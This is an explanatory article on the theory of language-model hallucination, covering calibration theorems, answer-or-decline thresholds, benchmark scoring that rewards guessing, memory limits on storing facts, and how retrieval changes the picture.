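The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, sounds like a claim that hallucination is inevitable. Several other researchers have argued for this on different grounds, and Das and Srivastava cite a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues that reaches the same conclusion without assuming calibration. Other theoretical work has found that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

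A system that never hallucinates is easy to describe. Kalai and colleagues suggest combining a calculator with a database of questions and answers. The system gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and answers "I don't know" to everything outside its range. In OpenAI's summary of their work, they call it a common misconception that hallucination is inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. Kalai and Vempala also say that their theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable.

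Both sides can be right because they are describing different systems. The theorems apply to a model that imitates its training text. If passages about a person's birthday usually give a date, a model that imitates them well will usually give one too, whether or not it has learned the correct date. The database doesn't imitate anything, so the theorems don't imply that it will make errors.

Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. Such examples show how often writers lacked an answer, but the model needs to decline when it lacks the answer itself. An obituary writer knows the date of birth and has no reason to express doubt. A model that has never seen that obituary will learn from thousands of others that obituaries state the date confidently.

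A model that declines to answer more often than its training text does is miscalibrated in the sense of these theorems. Kalai and colleagues (2026) accept this and conclude that models trained to be reliable should be poorly calibrated. Such a model can still judge accurately how likely it is to be right. It could work out that every date has a probability of 1/365 and decline for that reason, even though its output would then no longer match the frequencies in ordinary text.

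If half the texts about unseen birthdays say "I don't know", the best prediction has a loss of 3.64 nats, and sampling from it gives a false date 49.9 per cent of the time. A model that instead gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the dates states a false date only 1 per cent of the time, but its loss on the same texts rises to 5.26 nats. Further pretraining would move the model back towards the first prediction, so a developer who wants the second has to train it for something other than predicting text.

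## Deciding when a model should answer

### The answering threshold

To train or test a model on when to decline, a developer has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p > L/(1 + L), so the model should answer if p is above this threshold and decline if it is below. For a threshold t, the matching penalty is L = t/(1 − t), which is 3 points when t = 0.75.

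Kalai and colleagues (2026) also state the rule without negative scores. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores above, so the best choice is the same under both.

The table applies the rule to an unseen birthday and a half-remembered one. For the half-remembered birthday, one date has a probability of 0.6 and the other 364 share the remaining 0.4 equally. The last two columns give the average points for naming the most probable date.

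| Penalty L | Threshold t | Unseen birthday | Half-remembered birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.99 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.99 | −0.60 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −8.97 | −3.00 |

The model should name the half-remembered date if the penalty is below 1.5 points. It should guess the unseen birthday only if the penalty is below 1/364 of a point.

The minimum loss alone isn't enough to decide whether a model should answer. For the half-remembered birthday, the minimum is 3.03 nats, about the same as for 21 equally likely dates. But the best answer is right 60 per cent of the time for the half-remembered birthday, and only 5 per cent of the time for the 21 dates.

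A model can also give a less precise answer. If a birthday is known only to be in May, an exact date has a 1 in 31 chance of being right, while "in May" is certain to be right. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) notes that bluffs tend to be too specific, such as an exact date instead of a season.

The rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a random date for a stranger will answer at any threshold below 0.9 and nearly always lose points.

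### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, so the penalty and the threshold are both zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under such grading. At least one plausible answer has a nonzero probability, so giving it has a positive expected score, while declining scores zero. A model that guesses at 3,650 unseen birthdays will get about ten right and rank above an otherwise identical model that declines.

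"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that only one, WildBench, gives credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a guess may still score higher than "I don't know".

Another of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. This doesn't measure hallucination either, because a model that always answered wrongly and stated a confidence of zero would have a calibration error of zero.

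Kalai and colleagues show how much the scoring matters by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Response | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0 per cent | 20.6 per cent |
| Wrong | 20.8 per cent | 76.8 per cent |
| Declined | 63.2 per cent | 2.6 per cent |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model. With any penalty above 0.08 points, GPT-5-mini is.

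When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent and o4-mini's was 20.2 per cent. GPT-5-mini answered nearly all the questions it had previously declined. Assuming its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, only about 9 per cent of these extra answers were right, compared with 43 per cent when it had chosen which questions to answer. So it had mostly declined the questions it was least likely to get right.

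### Telling models the penalty

A model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't told about. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest what they call an open rubric, which states the scoring in the question. A closed rubric leaves the scoring out. They tested both on SimpleQA in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The study also examined whether each kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method was a simple consistency check. The model answers the question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it declines to answer.

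The next table shows the results with a closed rubric, as percentages. We can calculate the shares of wrong and declined answers from the published scores for penalties of 0 and 1, to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Correct / wrong / declined | The same with the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
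| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the four models. But it lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

With open rubrics, the researchers stated a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. When the penalty was 0, declining was pointless, so they changed the check to pick the better of the two answers. The table shows the average points per question for penalties of 0 and 1.

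| Model | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0 with check | Penalty 1 | Penalty 1 with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check now raised the score of every model, including at penalties of 3 and 9. Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose.

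The models still didn't decline often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75 per cent of the answers a model gave were right. A model with accurate probabilities that followed the rule would answer only when it was more than 75 per cent sure, so on average more than 75 per cent of its answers would be right.

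These error rates are probably higher than those on everyday questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page about a revised version of the test, the original questions were difficult for GPT-4. A slightly later result covers GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The website Live in the Future reports that it answered 57 per cent of questions correctly, the highest score at the time, on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten. This implies that just under 40 per cent of all its responses were wrong and that it declined about 5 per cent of the questions.

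Users rarely state a threshold in ordinary conversation, so open rubrics don't settle which one a chatbot should use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for a lift. Closed rubrics, which don't state a threshold, are more like real use and could test whether a model judges the stakes correctly. The three-way scoring also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

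### When false claims get the same confidence as true ones

The consistency check works well when a model spreads its probability widely. If a model picks from 365 equally likely dates, two of its answers will match with a probability of only 1 in 365. Most wrong answers that pass the check are ones the model gives repeatedly. A higher threshold would remove these too if the model were less confident in them than in its correct answers.

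*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves that this isn't always possible. It considers a model that sees a claim, such as "Ana's birthday is 4 May", and states the probability that it is true. All the true claims are in the training data, and every other claim counts as false. The true claims are a tiny, random selection of all plausible claims, but the model's memory is too small to store all the true ones exactly.

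A 4-bit code illustrates the result. Suppose a fixed rule assigns each of the 365 dates one of 16 codes, with about the same number of dates per code. For every person, the model stores only the code of the correct date. When it sees a claim, it checks whether the claimed date has the stored code. True claims always match, and so does about one false claim in 16. The model has no other information, so it must give the same confidence to every claim that matches.

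If half the claims in a test are true, a matching claim is true 16 times out of 17, so the model should give it a probability of 0.94. It should give a claim that doesn't match a probability of zero. A threshold between zero and 0.94 lets through all the true claims and one in every 16 false claims, while a higher threshold rejects every claim.

Guo and Li prove that the best possible model always behaves like this. Let ε_K be the average log loss allowed on true claims and ε_N the average allowed on false ones, both in nats. The model that needs the least memory gives every true claim the same confidence x*, gives x* to a share q* of the false claims too, and gives zero to the rest, where

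x* = e^(−ε_K)

q* = ε_N / [−ln(1 − x*)]

memory per fact = log₂(1/q*) bits

Each extra bit per fact therefore halves the share of false claims that receive high confidence. The share is 6 per cent with 4 bits and 0.1 per cent with 10 bits.

A model with too little memory to store every fact in full does best to store a few bits about each one, because the first few bits rule out most of the false claims. In our example, storing 4 bits for everyone gives an average loss of 0.12 nats per claim. Storing 8 bits for half the people and nothing for the others would let a threshold separate the facts the model knows well from those it is unsure about. But the average loss would rise to 0.35 nats, because the model would have to give a probability of 0.5 to every claim about the people it knows nothing about.

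Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, work out how many false claims a threshold must let through. Let α be the recall, the share of true claims that the model accepts, and β the false-positive rate, the share of false claims that it accepts. If the scores contain at most R nats of information per fact, and true claims are rare enough, then

β ≥ exp[−(R + h(α))/α]

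where h is the binary entropy in nats. To see why, note that separating true from false claims this well takes at least the KL divergence between the two sets of yes-or-no decisions:

R ≥ α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/(1 − β)]

The right-hand side is at least α ln(1/β) − h(α), and rearranging gives the bound.

With 4 nats (5.8 bits) of information per fact, a model that accepts every true claim must also accept at least 1.8 per cent of the false ones. If it accepts only 90 per cent of the true claims, the minimum falls to 0.8 per cent. For birthdays, with 364 false dates per person, this lowers the minimum from about seven accepted false dates to three. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but can't eliminate them unless the model rejects everything.

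### Scoring one claim and choosing among 365 dates

These results are consistent with our earlier finding that a model with little information about a birthday should have low confidence in every date, because they concern a different question. When a model predicts a birthday, its probabilities for the 365 dates must add up to 1. With a 4-bit code, about 23 dates remain, each with a probability of about 4 per cent, so a threshold of 50 per cent rejects them all.

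When the model scores claims one at a time, the probabilities for different dates don't have to add up to 1. The right confidence depends on what fraction of the claims in the test are true. If half are true, the right confidence in a claim with a matching date is 94 per cent. If the test instead included all 365 dates for every person, only about 1 in 23 matching claims would be true, and the right confidence would be 4 per cent, as before.

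A program could therefore catch many of these errors by asking the model about every date. If 23 dates for one person each had a confidence of 94 per cent, at least 22 of them must be wrong, and the program should decline to answer. Guo and Li's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only methods that use one claim's score and their random facts have no rule such as one birthday per person.

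The singleton bound in the previous section concerns facts missing from the training data, but in Guo and Li's theorem the model has seen every fact and makes errors because it can't store them all precisely.

Guo and Li tested the theory by training small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, the models gave some false strings as much confidence as the true ones. The models' scores contained only about 12 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum for the losses they reached. The match was not exact, because the scores of both true and false strings spread out when training gave little weight to the true ones. Giving more weight to true strings made the models accept more of them, but also many more false ones.

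Results were similar for Qwen3.5-2B, an open model, fine-tuned on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or real book identifiers (ISBNs). But the fine-tuned models stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter, about a tenth as much as the small transformers.

### Unlearned facts and unsettled answers

If the best answer has a probability below the threshold, the model should decline, whatever the reason for its uncertainty. Looking up the answer can then help if it exists and the model hasn't learned it, but not if it is still unsettled, like the result of tomorrow's coin toss.

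As with the four yes-or-no questions in the background section, a probability of 0.5 for "yes" doesn't show which is the case. The answer may be fixed but unlearned, or it may vary and be yes half the time. A single answer has the same probabilities in both cases, but two independent answers to the same question don't:

| Two answers | Fixed but unlearned | Varies each time |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
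| One yes, one no | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both no | 0.5 | 0.25 |

*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), by Johnson and colleagues, uses this difference to train models that can report what they don't know. The model learns to predict pairs of answers and can see one while predicting the other, which the researchers call cheating. Seeing an answer helps only if the model was missing information about the question, so an accurate model changes its prediction for a fixed fact it hasn't learned but not for a coin toss. After training, the researchers present the model's own guess as if it were an expert's answer and measure how much its prediction changes.

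For yes-or-no questions, the calculation is simple. Let θ be the true probability of yes for a question, which the model may not know. Two independent answers are both yes with probability θ², so averaging over everything the model considers possible gives

P(both yes) − P(yes)² = variance of θ

In the table, this is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the fixed answer and 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the one that varies. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model with accurate probabilities for pairs can give confidence intervals for the true probabilities and test whether a response's true probability is zero.

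The method could in principle recognise an unseen birthday as a fixed fact. If the training data had two independent records for each of many people, the model could learn that birthdays don't vary between records, then apply this to people whose birthdays it hasn't seen. Such pairs are hard to get because a singleton has only one record, and two web pages that copied the same source aren't independent.

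Ahdritz and colleagues, whose comparison of small and large models we described in the background section, tried to rule out the possibility that a classifier could do well just because small and large models tend to be unsure about the same words. They compared only words for which the small model had similar entropy, and balanced the words that came before them. Within such a group, the small model's entropy scored about 0.54, barely above the chance score of 0.5, while classifiers that used the internal activity of a LLaMA model scored 0.93 or more. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia still scored about 0.8 on computer code.

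These tests left out borderline cases, in which the large model was neither nearly certain nor about as unsure as the small one. When one experiment included them, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75 per cent.

They also tried a method that needs no larger model and resembles the test with pairs. They completed a prompt with one of the model's own guesses, placed this in front of the original prompt, and checked whether the model repeated the guess. A model that repeats it probably lacked the information. If instead many continuations are equally natural, seeing one in another document shouldn't change the model's prediction much. The method worked in a small model trained on artificial questions, but it scored only about 0.7 with LLaMA 7B and was close to chance with Pythia models.

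Researchers have also compared several models trained for the same task. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) describes the usual interpretation, which treats disagreement between the models as a sign of missing knowledge and high average entropy as a sign that the answer is inherently uncertain. This interpretation can be wrong for unseen birthdays. If every model makes the best possible prediction, a probability of 1/365 for each date, they all agree and have high entropy, so the birthday looks inherently uncertain, like a coin toss. The models disagree only if they are overconfident about different dates.

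In theory, we can split a prediction's entropy exactly:

H(answer) = H(answer | θ) + I(answer; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, treated as uncertain. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the right parameters, and the mutual information is the part due to missing knowledge. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that nobody has a practical way to estimate this mutual information at the scale of language models, and uses an approximation based on variance instead.

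A question can also be ambiguous. "When was John Smith born?" has many correct answers until we know which John Smith it means. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) generates several clarified versions of a question and several answers to each. The question is probably ambiguous if the answers differ between versions, and the model probably lacks knowledge if they differ within one version. The method then produces a set of answers designed to include a correct one with a chosen probability. On average, these sets were about as large as those from a variant that considered only ambiguity.

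### What retrieval changes

Many chatbots can search the web or a database and add what they find to the prompt, which researchers call retrieval. Retrieval lowers the minimum loss because the minimum depends on the information available to the predictor. If the search finds a reliable record of a person's birthday, the minimum falls from 5.90 nats to zero, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

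Real searches sometimes fail. Suppose a search finds a record for 70 per cent of people, and a failed search gives no clue to the date. If the records are always right, the minimum is 0.3 × 5.90 = 1.77 nats per question. If one record in ten is wrong, perhaps because it belongs to someone with the same name, the minimum rises to 2.41 nats, assuming the true date is then equally likely to be any of the others.

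Without a search, the model should decline to guess a stranger's birthday and score zero. If it searches, it has a 70 per cent chance of finding a record, and an answer based on that record has a 90 per cent chance of being right. At a penalty of 1, the model scores an average of 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.56 points per question. At a penalty of 9, searching doesn't raise the average score, because 90 per cent is exactly the threshold for answering. To gain points at that penalty, the model would need a more reliable source or a second independent record that confirms the first.

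Guo and Li point out that retrieval also removes the limit on memory, because the facts no longer have to fit into the model's parameters. Retrieval doesn't help when the answer is still unsettled, or when nobody has recorded the fact where the search can reach it. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will therefore never reach 100 per cent on real questions, however good search becomes. So even a model that can search the whole web needs a threshold for declining to answer.
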